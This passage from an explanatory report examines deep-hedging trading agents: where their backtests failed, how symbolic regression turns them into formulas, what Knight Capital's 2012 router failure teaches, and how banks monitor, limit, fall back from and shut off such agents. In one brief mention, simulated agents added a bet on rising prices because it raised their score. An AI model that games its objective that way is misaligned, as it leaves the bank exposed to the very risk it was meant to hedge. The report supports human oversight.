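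The agent could not detect this because none of its four inputs records how implied volatility has recently responded to the index. A SHAP chart from January 2022 could have correctly shown that the agent hedged less when implied volatility was high, without showing that the reason for doing so was about to weaken.

The agent failed by the measure it had trained on, which adds up the losses day by day. But neither kind of variance was significantly different from that of Black-Scholes, so a bank that looked only at results after 21 days might not have noticed a problem.

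### 2023: when Black-Scholes was nearly perfect

In 2023, moves in the index alone explained 85.8% of the variation in call prices, the most in any test year. The correlation between the index and implied volatility was only −0.08. The agent therefore had little to correct, but it still hedged 0.019 less than Black-Scholes on average.

Its ordinary variance was therefore 69% higher than the Black-Scholes variance of 0.049, but the difference was small in absolute terms. On an index of 100, the standard deviation of the 21-day results was about 0.29, compared with about 0.22 for Black-Scholes. Many of the extra deviations were gains, because the index rose that year and the agent had sold less of it short. The agent's downside variance was lower than that of Black-Scholes.

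The gains still count as a hedging failure because they came from exposure to the index, and the same exposure would have produced losses in a falling market. A hedger who minds only losses might disagree. The link between the index and implied volatility was weak in both 2022 and 2023, and whether the agent lost reward depended heavily on the direction of the index.

### Rewriting the agent as a formula

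Zernikov then distilled each agent into a formula using symbolic regression, in which a program searches combinations of arithmetic operations for expressions that are both short and accurate. Each formula was a correction to add to the Black-Scholes delta, using only moneyness, time left and implied volatility. Zernikov chose the simplest formula whose error on the validation year was within 10% of the lowest, without using data from the test year.

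The formula for 2016 is

hedge = delta + σ(e^m − 2.949)

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Here σ is implied volatility and m is forward moneyness, the forward price of the index divided by the strike. If m = 1 and σ = 0.20, the correction is 0.20 × (2.718 − 2.949), or about −0.046. A delta of 0.51 becomes a hedge of 0.46.

Traders who complain that a network gives them nothing to dispute can dispute this formula, because it shows behavior that would be hard to find in the network's 67,000 weights. At an implied volatility of 40%, the correction doubles to −0.092, so the formula cuts the hedge most when traders expect the largest price moves. It also has no term for the time left. One day before maturity it still subtracts 0.046, although a change in volatility then hardly affects the call's price. And if m = 0.90 and σ = 0.20, a thirty-day call has a delta of about 0.04 and the correction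 is −0.10, so the formula gives no hedge at all.

The formulas are only rough explanations of the agents. Their positions had an average correlation of 0.995 with the agents' positions, but a high correlation was to be expected, because every formula starts from the Black-Scholes delta and the agents' positions were never far from it. The formulas missed the agents' positions by 0.021 on average, which is large compared with the agents' average departure from Black-Scholes of about 0.031.

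As hedges, they did better than the agents:

| Years significantly better than Black-Scholes | Agents | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 5 | 6 |
| Average of the worst 5% of results | 1 | 6 |
| Downside variance | 7 | 8 |

A rough copy of an agent can beat the original if some of what it leaves out is noise. Zernikov tested this by smoothing small irregularities in the agents' policies, which changed their positions by only 0.006 on average. The smoothed agents beat Black-Scholes on the worst 5% of results in four years, compared with one year for the original agents. This is some of the best evidence for Rudin's view that simple models can match complex ones, though only for hedging without trading costs.

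The formulas also failed in the same years and on the same measures as the agents. In 2022 the selected formula earned about 2.4 units less reward than Black-Scholes, while the agent earned 1.9 less. Fitting separate formulas to three ranges of moneyness reduced the formulas' shortfall only to 2.2. The constant 2.949 reflects how option prices behaved in the training years, and nobody can tell from reading it when it will go out of date.

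### Simpler rules and older agents

The network itself was probably not the main cause of the failures. Zernikov also tested a correction in the style of Hull and White, with three coefficients fitted to data from the year before each test. It earned 2.3 units less reward than Black-Scholes in 2022 and raised ordinary variance by 31% in 2023. Any hedge that relies on the usual link between the index and volatility has the same risk, whether or not it uses a network.

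This correction explains only part of what the agents learned. Its downside variance was significantly higher than the agents' in three years and never significantly lower. It did especially badly in 2015, when it earned 4.2 units less reward than Black-Scholes, while the agent earned 1.9 more. Zernikov also tried hedging a fixed fraction of delta, chosen each year from the previous year's data, much like the nine-tenths rule. This approach earned significantly less reward than the agents in five years and never significantly more.

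A bank might also keep using an agent for years without retraining it. To test this, Zernikov froze each agent and ran it on its own test year and every later one, which gives 45 combinations. Downside variance was lower than for Black-Scholes in 36 of them and never significantly higher. Ordinary variance was lower in only 10 and significantly higher in 17. The protection against bad results therefore seems fairly durable, but the 45 results are far from independent, since all nine agents were tested on 2023 and only one on 2015.

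Average profit was higher than for Black-Scholes in 43 of the 45. One would expect this from hedgers that short too little of an index that usually rises, so it is weak evidence of skill.

### Other tests on market data

Zernikov took most of the design from *Empirical deep hedging*, in which Mikkilä and Kanniainen (2023) trained an agent directly on market prices instead of simulated ones. Kanniainen's slides of the same title (2023) give the details. The agent traded hourly for five days at a time and paid costs of 0.01%. The researchers trained it on prices from 2006 to 2011, validated it on 2012 and tested it only on 2013.

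The standard deviation of results for the agent trained on market data was 0.1415% of the index, compared with 0.1515% for Black-Scholes. A second agent, trained on simulated Heston prices, barely improved on Black-Scholes, at 0.1502%. The first agent also earned the highest reward at all three levels of risk aversion the researchers tried.

Their reward is the profit minus ξ times its absolute value. They intended it as an hour-by-hour approximation to the average profit minus ξ standard deviations, which penalises deviations above and below the average equally. But with ξ = 1 the reward does not depend on the size of gains, and with ξ = 2 a loss is penalised three times as heavily as an equal gain. This asymmetry carried over to Zernikov's agents, so part of what they learned comes from a simplification in someone else's reward.

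The larger weakness is that the test covers only one year. Zernikov's agents looked like a clear success in 2021 and a failure in 2022, so the conclusion from a one-year test would have depended on the year chosen.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, the agent trained on data from 1996 to 2017 and hedged a changing book of client options from 2018 to August 2023. It was trained to limit losses in the worst 5% of results over 40 days. Those losses averaged 3.1% less than with delta hedging. They were 8.9% smaller in volatile, falling markets but 7% to 10% larger in rising ones.

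This agent's leftover bet was the opposite of the one in Zernikov's study. When the client book would lose money from a rising index, the agent bought too little of the index to offset the loss, which left the dealer better off if prices fell. Both studies used S&P 500 options and TD3, but the books and the measures of risk differed. A bank therefore can't assume that training on market data will produce a particular correction.

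The researchers also looked for the source of the bet by retraining the agent on different market data. When prices were simulated with constant volatility and no drift, the bet disappeared and the agent did slightly worse than delta hedging. When prices were historical but option values came from a constant-volatility formula, about half of the bet remained. These tests are more informative than a chart of input importance because they link the agent's behaviour to particular features of its training data.

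Agents don't always beat the classical hedges. Kumar (2026), in *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions*, trained three networks to hedge Bitcoin options with trading costs. On every measure, all three did worse than Black-Scholes, Leland's hedge and a no-transaction band. The band hedge traded about an eighth as often as Black-Scholes. But the networks' inputs did not include their current holding, so the poor results may be due more to this design than to deep hedging in general.

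### The limits of backtests

These studies report hundreds or thousands of test episodes, but many options share the same few weeks of market history. Zernikov's 759 episodes in 2022 come from at most twelve separate 21-day periods. In 2017, two periods accounted for 56% of the excess variance from all the periods in which the agent did worse. Kumar's 11,546 episodes come from 16 days.

The choice of resampling method can change the conclusion. In the market-maker study, the agent improved the worst 5% of results by 2.5 points compared with delta hedging. When the researchers resampled the starting dates of the test periods, the 95% confidence interval was 1.1 to 3.8. When they resampled blocks of 63 trading days, which better reflects how market conditions persist, the interval was −2.1 to 8.1, so the agent may have been no better than delta hedging.

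One unusual year can also dominate the average. In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent could trade a second option as well as the index. Over 15 separate periods from 2019 to 2022, its results varied less than those of a standard hedge with the same two instruments. Most of that advantage came from 2020, and in 2021 and 2022 the agent's results varied more than the standard hedge's.

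Having few separate periods matters most when failures are rare. Zernikov's agents lost significant reward in one year out of nine. If each year were an independent draw, that would be consistent with an annual chance of failure anywhere from 0.3% to 48%. A bank can't narrow this range by adding options from the same nine years.

Backtests also simplify trading. Zernikov valued options at the mid-price, halfway between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. In the delta-vega study, the distance from the mid-price to either quote averaged 0.56% of the option's price in 2019 and 1.94% in 2020. For a call worth 2.29, those averages equal 0.013 and 0.044. The 2020 figure is almost as large as the hedging errors discussed here, and it comes from a crisis year, when accurate prices matter most.

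The agent's trades also can't move historical prices, so none of these tests includes the effect of a large bank's own selling on prices in March 2020. Zernikov's test leaves out trading costs as well.

Researchers can weaken a test by making choices after they have seen its results. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (Lucius, Koch and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that adjusts a position in an S&P 500 fund. The researchers tried twelve combinations of trading frequency and slippage (an extra cost per trade) and chose one partly for its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the variability of returns) in the test period. The chosen combination had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 and used the lowest of the four slippage levels.

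The best of twelve unrelated strategies with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, on average, over a four-year test. These twelve were closely related, so luck would have added less, but the 0.50 is still not a clean test result. Lucius and colleagues acknowledge that its confidence interval overlaps with the one for simply holding the fund.

Zernikov's study is better protected, because the network, inputs and reward largely come from a paper whose data ended in 2013, before the first test year. The explanations of the 2022 and 2023 failures are less secure, because Zernikov looked for them after seeing the results. With many possible statistics and only nine years, some statistic will always make a bad year stand out. The VIX evidence makes the explanation of 2022 credible. A stricter test would be to fix in advance how weak the link between the index and volatility must become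 before the bank returns to the Black-Scholes hedge, and then check whether that rule helps in years nobody has yet examined.

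## Live trading: failures, monitoring and shut-off controls

A rule for returning to the Black-Scholes hedge helps only if the bank's systems carry it out in time. In live trading, an agent depends on data feeds, servers, order routers and people. Any of these can fail, and the best-documented failure of this kind involved no learned model.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, made an error that cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error back nine years.

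Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was full.

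In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with that setting arrived on August 1, the seven updated servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Knight accounted for over half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%.

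Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raise an alarm or block orders. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

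On average, the total position grew by about $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit had been able to block orders, it would have done so within about a second. Knight lost roughly 7% of the position, and at that rate the error would have cost about $140,000. No one watching a screen could have reacted that fast. Knight already had the technology, since one of its trading groups used automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

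Explaining the model would not have revealed this fault, which was in the installation. A hedging agent can fail in the same way. Suppose a bank validates a new version of its agent, installs it on seven servers and leaves the old version on the eighth. Every SHAP chart and stress test of the new version may be correct, but none applies to the eighth server. Lucius and colleagues suggest a nightly job that replays the saved policy to confirm it still behaves as expected. If the bank ran this job on every live server with the same stored inputs, the eighth server's positions would not match those of the other seven.

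### Why there is little public evidence on learned agents

The experiments described so far used simulated or historical prices, or live prices with simulated money. There is little public evidence on how learned agents fail in live trading, partly because firms give few of them much freedom. In a June 2026 draft of sound practices for AI, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading. That finding doesn't cover small hedging networks, which are not generative.

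Firms also have good reasons to keep failures private. A published account could reveal their positions and methods, damage their reputation and prompt lawsuits. Knight's failure became public because it disrupted the market and led to an SEC investigation. A hedge that is 0.05 of a share too small doesn't disrupt the market, and its losses may look like an ordinary poor quarter for the desk. The lack of published failures is therefore weak evidence that learned agents are safe.

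The FSB does describe one agent-like project that fell short in testing. A large international bank developed a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing model. It did not do so consistently, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use. The bank is anonymous, and such cases become public only when someone chooses to share them. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this public-private advisory group suggested in June that more standardised reporting of AI incidents would help firms learn from each other's failures.

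### What to monitor

The Bank of England (2026) summarises meetings it held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer a tenable basis for validating increasingly complex AI, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. These firms would save themselves work if supervisors agreed, but monitoring can also catch faults that an explanation can't, such as bad data.

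In October 2011, Knight tested its backup systems over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its desks was still using the test data to generate live quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A hedging agent will also return a position if its data are old or missing. The pipeline that Lucius and colleagues built can carry an implied volatility forward for up to two days, and their trading environment replaces missing numbers with zeros. If the inputs have already been rescaled around their training averages, a zero represents the average value. The agent could then receive an average volatility when the feed breaks during a crash, so the bank has to check the data before cleaning them.

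The next check is whether the inputs lie within the range of the training data. For policy B, which stops hedging above 40% volatility, an alarm set at the highest volatility in the training data would go off before the fault did any damage. But checking each input separately can miss an unusual combination. Suppose share-price moves and changes in implied volatility have a correlation of −0.9 in the training data. On a day when both are 1.5 standard deviations below average, neither is unusual alone. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is 6.7 for that day, compared with 1.5 for a day when they move equally far in opposite directions. The monitor can also use data that the agent doesn't receive, such as how implied volatility has recently responded to the index.

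Tracking how far an agent's hedge is from a benchmark hedge shows unusual decisions before they affect profits. If the agent normally stays within 0.05 of the benchmark delta but differs by 0.15 one morning, someone can investigate that day. The agent may be right, but the bank should know why the gap has grown.

Turnover, the amount the agent trades, is just as quick to observe. An agent that trades a tenth of a share per option each day, at a share price of 100 and a trading cost of 0.1%, pays 0.01 per option each day. That cost triples if turnover triples. If the cost triples while turnover stays the same, the problem is probably in the market, so the bank should record the two separately. Knight could have run a simple turnover check by comparing the orders that left its router with those that entered it. Turnover is less useful for an agent that rarely trades. The configuration that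 Lucius and colleagues chose trades once every 25 trading days, which gives about ten observations a year.

Hedging errors take longer to interpret. The bank compares their average and spread with what it expected from earlier tests and with the errors of a simulated Black-Scholes hedge. It should compare the size of the errors as well as the average profits, because a difference in profit over one month may mainly reflect whether the share rose or fell.

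Finally, the bank can watch for disagreement between separately trained agents, which is more likely in conditions where they had little training data. But agents trained on the same data can make the same mistake. All three of Zernikov's training runs lost reward in 2022, so agreement is much weaker evidence that agents are reliable than disagreement is that they are not.

### How long it takes to detect a problem

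Suppose the daily hedging error normally averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.10. The market changes, and the average becomes a loss of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the average over n days has a standard error of 0.10/√n. The loss reaches two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.10 / 0.05)² = 16 days

By day 16, the agent has lost an average of 0.80 per option, more than a third of the thirty-day call's price of 2.29. This estimate is optimistic, because the measured average that day is as likely to be below the alarm level as above it. The bank needs 36 days of data for an 84% chance of detection, and the expected loss by then is 1.80. A lower alarm level would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. Even with the alarm set at two standard errors, a bank that checks a rolling 16-day average every day would get about two false alarms a year.

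Measures of overall profit can take far longer to reveal a problem. Lucius and colleagues recommend monitoring the rolling Sharpe ratio, and their agent's ratio was 0.50 in the test period. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T after T years, so it takes about (2/0.50)² = 16 years of data for a ratio of 0.50 to be two standard errors above zero. Monitoring the ratio can therefore reveal a disaster, but it is too slow to show that a modest advantage has disappeared.

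A bank can detect some problems sooner by monitoring the assumption behind the hedge. Suppose the smaller hedge of 0.45 relies on a correlation of −0.70 between the index and implied volatility, and the correlation weakens to −0.08, the level Zernikov found for 2023. The two values are two standard errors apart after about ten days, by a standard approximation. The bank can learn which correlation to watch from a good explanation of the agent. The FSB prefers firms to set performance thresholds before they see a model's outputs.

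Until an alarm goes off, only position limits can contain the damage. If the hedge has to stay within 0.10 of delta and the share moves by 5 in a day, the agent can do at most 0.50 worse than the delta hedge, before trading costs. Without that limit, if policy B holds no hedge for a call with a delta of 0.50, it can do 2.50 worse on the same move. The limit does not cap the losses of the delta hedge itself.

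### Limits, fallback and shut-off

Lucius and colleagues propose several guardrails for live use. A bank would cut the agent's positions to fit the desk's risk limits, halt trading when liquidity worsens, and log what the agent observed and what it chose. It would also set clear criteria for restricting or disabling the agent. They did not test these guardrails in live trading, and each one has drawbacks for a hedger.

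The first control is a limit on the size of each trade, applied before the order leaves the bank. Suppose a dealer has sold the thirty-day call and the agent may trade at most 0.10 of a share per option each day. The limit would block a mistaken order for ten shares. But when the share jumps from 100 to 105, delta rises from 0.51 to 0.81, and the agent can raise its holding only to 0.61. If the share then rises by another 1.00, the missing 0.20 of a share costs the dealer 0.20. A better limit would widen when delta moves, though it would then depend on the Black-Scholes formula and its inputs.

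Limits on the total position catch errors made up of many small trades, like Knight's. They have to count unfilled orders. Suppose an agent holds 0.30 of a share, its limit is 0.60, and it sends two orders to buy 0.20 each. If the system checks each order only against the current holding, it allows both, and the agent holds 0.70 once they fill. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that ignored unfilled orders.

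If an agent keeps reaching its limits or an alarm goes off, the bank can fall back to a simpler hedge, such as delta or a no-transaction band. Switching can be expensive in a stressed market. Suppose the bank owns the call and the agent is short 0.51 of a share when the price drops to 95, where delta is 0.19. Returning to delta means buying back 0.32 of a share, worth about 30. This costs 0.03 if the trading cost is 0.1%, but 0.30 if the crisis has raised it to 1%. If the bank doesn't switch, it would lose about 0.32 if the price rebounded by 1.00. The bank can reduce the switching cost by trading only to the nearest edge of a band around delta.

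The fallback also needs regular testing. During its crisis, Knight returned seven servers to earlier code that contained the fault. If a bank has not run its Black-Scholes hedge for a year, the volatility feed may have changed format or the newest options may be missing.

The last step is shut-off, in which the bank either cancels the agent's orders and keeps the existing hedge, or cancels the orders and sells the hedge too. A trader who is only speculating is safe with no position, but a bank that sells its hedge is still exposed to the option's risk.

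The dealer has sold the call for 2.29 and holds 0.51 of a share. If the share price jumps to 105, the call will be worth about 5.65.

| State of the hedge | Loss if the share goes from 100 to 105 | Further loss if it goes from 105 to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold at the start | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Kept at 0.51 | 0.81 | 1.92 |
| Raised to 0.81 at 105 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

These figures leave out trading costs and the passage of time. Keeping the old hedge is much better than selling it, but it fits less well as the price moves. Halting when liquidity worsens, as Lucius and colleagues propose, therefore saves trading costs but leaves the hedge outdated when that may be most dangerous. A bank needs someone who can take over the hedging when the agent stops, and another way to trade if the fault is in the router.

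Halting a whole market raises the same problem on a larger scale. Seers (2026) reports that the Bank of England is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A halt could interrupt that volatility, but it would also stop hedgers whose systems work properly from adjusting their positions, and they might all need to trade when the market reopened.

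### What the trading rules require

Regulators require some of these controls. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had violated the rule. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm have been subject to a set of technical standards known as RTS 6 since January 2018. The table gives the US rule as the SEC applied it to Knight in 2013 and the EU standards as originally adopted.

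| | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order leaves | Controls to block duplicate orders, orders outside set price or size limits, and orders that breach total credit or capital thresholds | Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages, and an automatic stop after a set number of repeated executions |
| Testing | A review of the controls at least once a year, and controls over the installation of new code | Tests away from live markets before use, and yearly stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |
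| Monitoring | Regular checks that the controls work, since watching positions cannot replace blocking orders | Real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by a risk function, with alerts within five seconds |
| Stopping | Procedures for incidents, including guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |

RTS 6 names specific tools, while the Market Access Rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The SEC determined what that standard meant for Knight only after the failure. Its summary of the rule does not mention a kill switch, but it faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally.

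Both sets of rules are better suited to catching errors like Knight's than a slightly wrong hedge. An agent that holds 0.45 when it should hold 0.50 sends no duplicate orders, stays within every price and size limit, and triggers no alert. RTS 6 requires an algorithm to keep working effectively in stressed markets, but it sets no standard for a good hedge. Its kill function cancels unexecuted orders but leaves existing positions in place, so the bank still has to manage the option.

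These rules also don't replace the ongoing monitoring that SR 26-2 describes. A bank could stay within every trading limit and still go months without noticing that its agent's hedging errors had grown.

### Human review and accountability

Many firms rely on a "human in the loop", a person who approves an AI system's actions before they take effect. According to Seers, Breeden told a central banking conference in June 2026 that relying on this for all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic". Members of the consortium made the same point that month, according to minutes the Bank of England published, and suggested using wargaming more, in which people simulate adverse events to see how a system would respond.

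If an agent adjusts 2,000 option hedges a day and a trader spends ten seconds on each, the review takes more than five and a half hours. Ten seconds might be enough to notice that a hedge of 4.5 shares is wrong, but not to decide between 0.45 and 0.50. The FSB lists as a common misconception about AI the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight, and it warns that people can come to rely too much on a system's output. At Knight, senior staff were watching the right account but couldn't tell what was happening.

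A bank can use people's time better by sending them only the unusual cases. In its final guidance in October 2026, the FSB called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For a hedging agent, a trigger could be a position more than 0.10 from delta or an implied volatility higher than any in the training data. While the agent waits for approval, the fallback hedge should take over until someone responds, because in a fast market a ten-minute wait amounts to a ten-minute shut-off.

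CFi.CN's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026) reports that the guidance also dropped earlier advice to treat AI as a "synthetic employee" and cautioned that AI may interpret its goals in unexpected ways. In the simulated tests, for example, the speculating agents added a bet on rising prices because it improved their score. A junior trader told to hedge would understand that this bet was not part of the job.

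Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more for firms than having a person in the loop. The article is about AI governance in general, but the principle suits hedging agents well because nobody can carefully approve every trade, whereas a named person can answer for the limits, the alarms, the fallback and the decision to keep using the agent.

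Naming a person responsible for the controls does not ensure that they work. The Market Access Rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure, after eight senior employees had signed their own. His certificate mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that the reviews behind it did not cover the possibility of a router malfunction. Everyone who signed believed that the firm met the rule.

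The person accountable for a hedging agent would need evidence that its controls work. They could have testers send the trading system an oversized order, a duplicate order and a volatility reading of 60%, then check that it blocks both orders and responds to the volatility reading by switching to the fallback hedge. Knight Capital's system kept sending orders while staff searched for the cause of its failure, so the accountable person would also need the authority to disconnect the agent before anyone knows why it failed.
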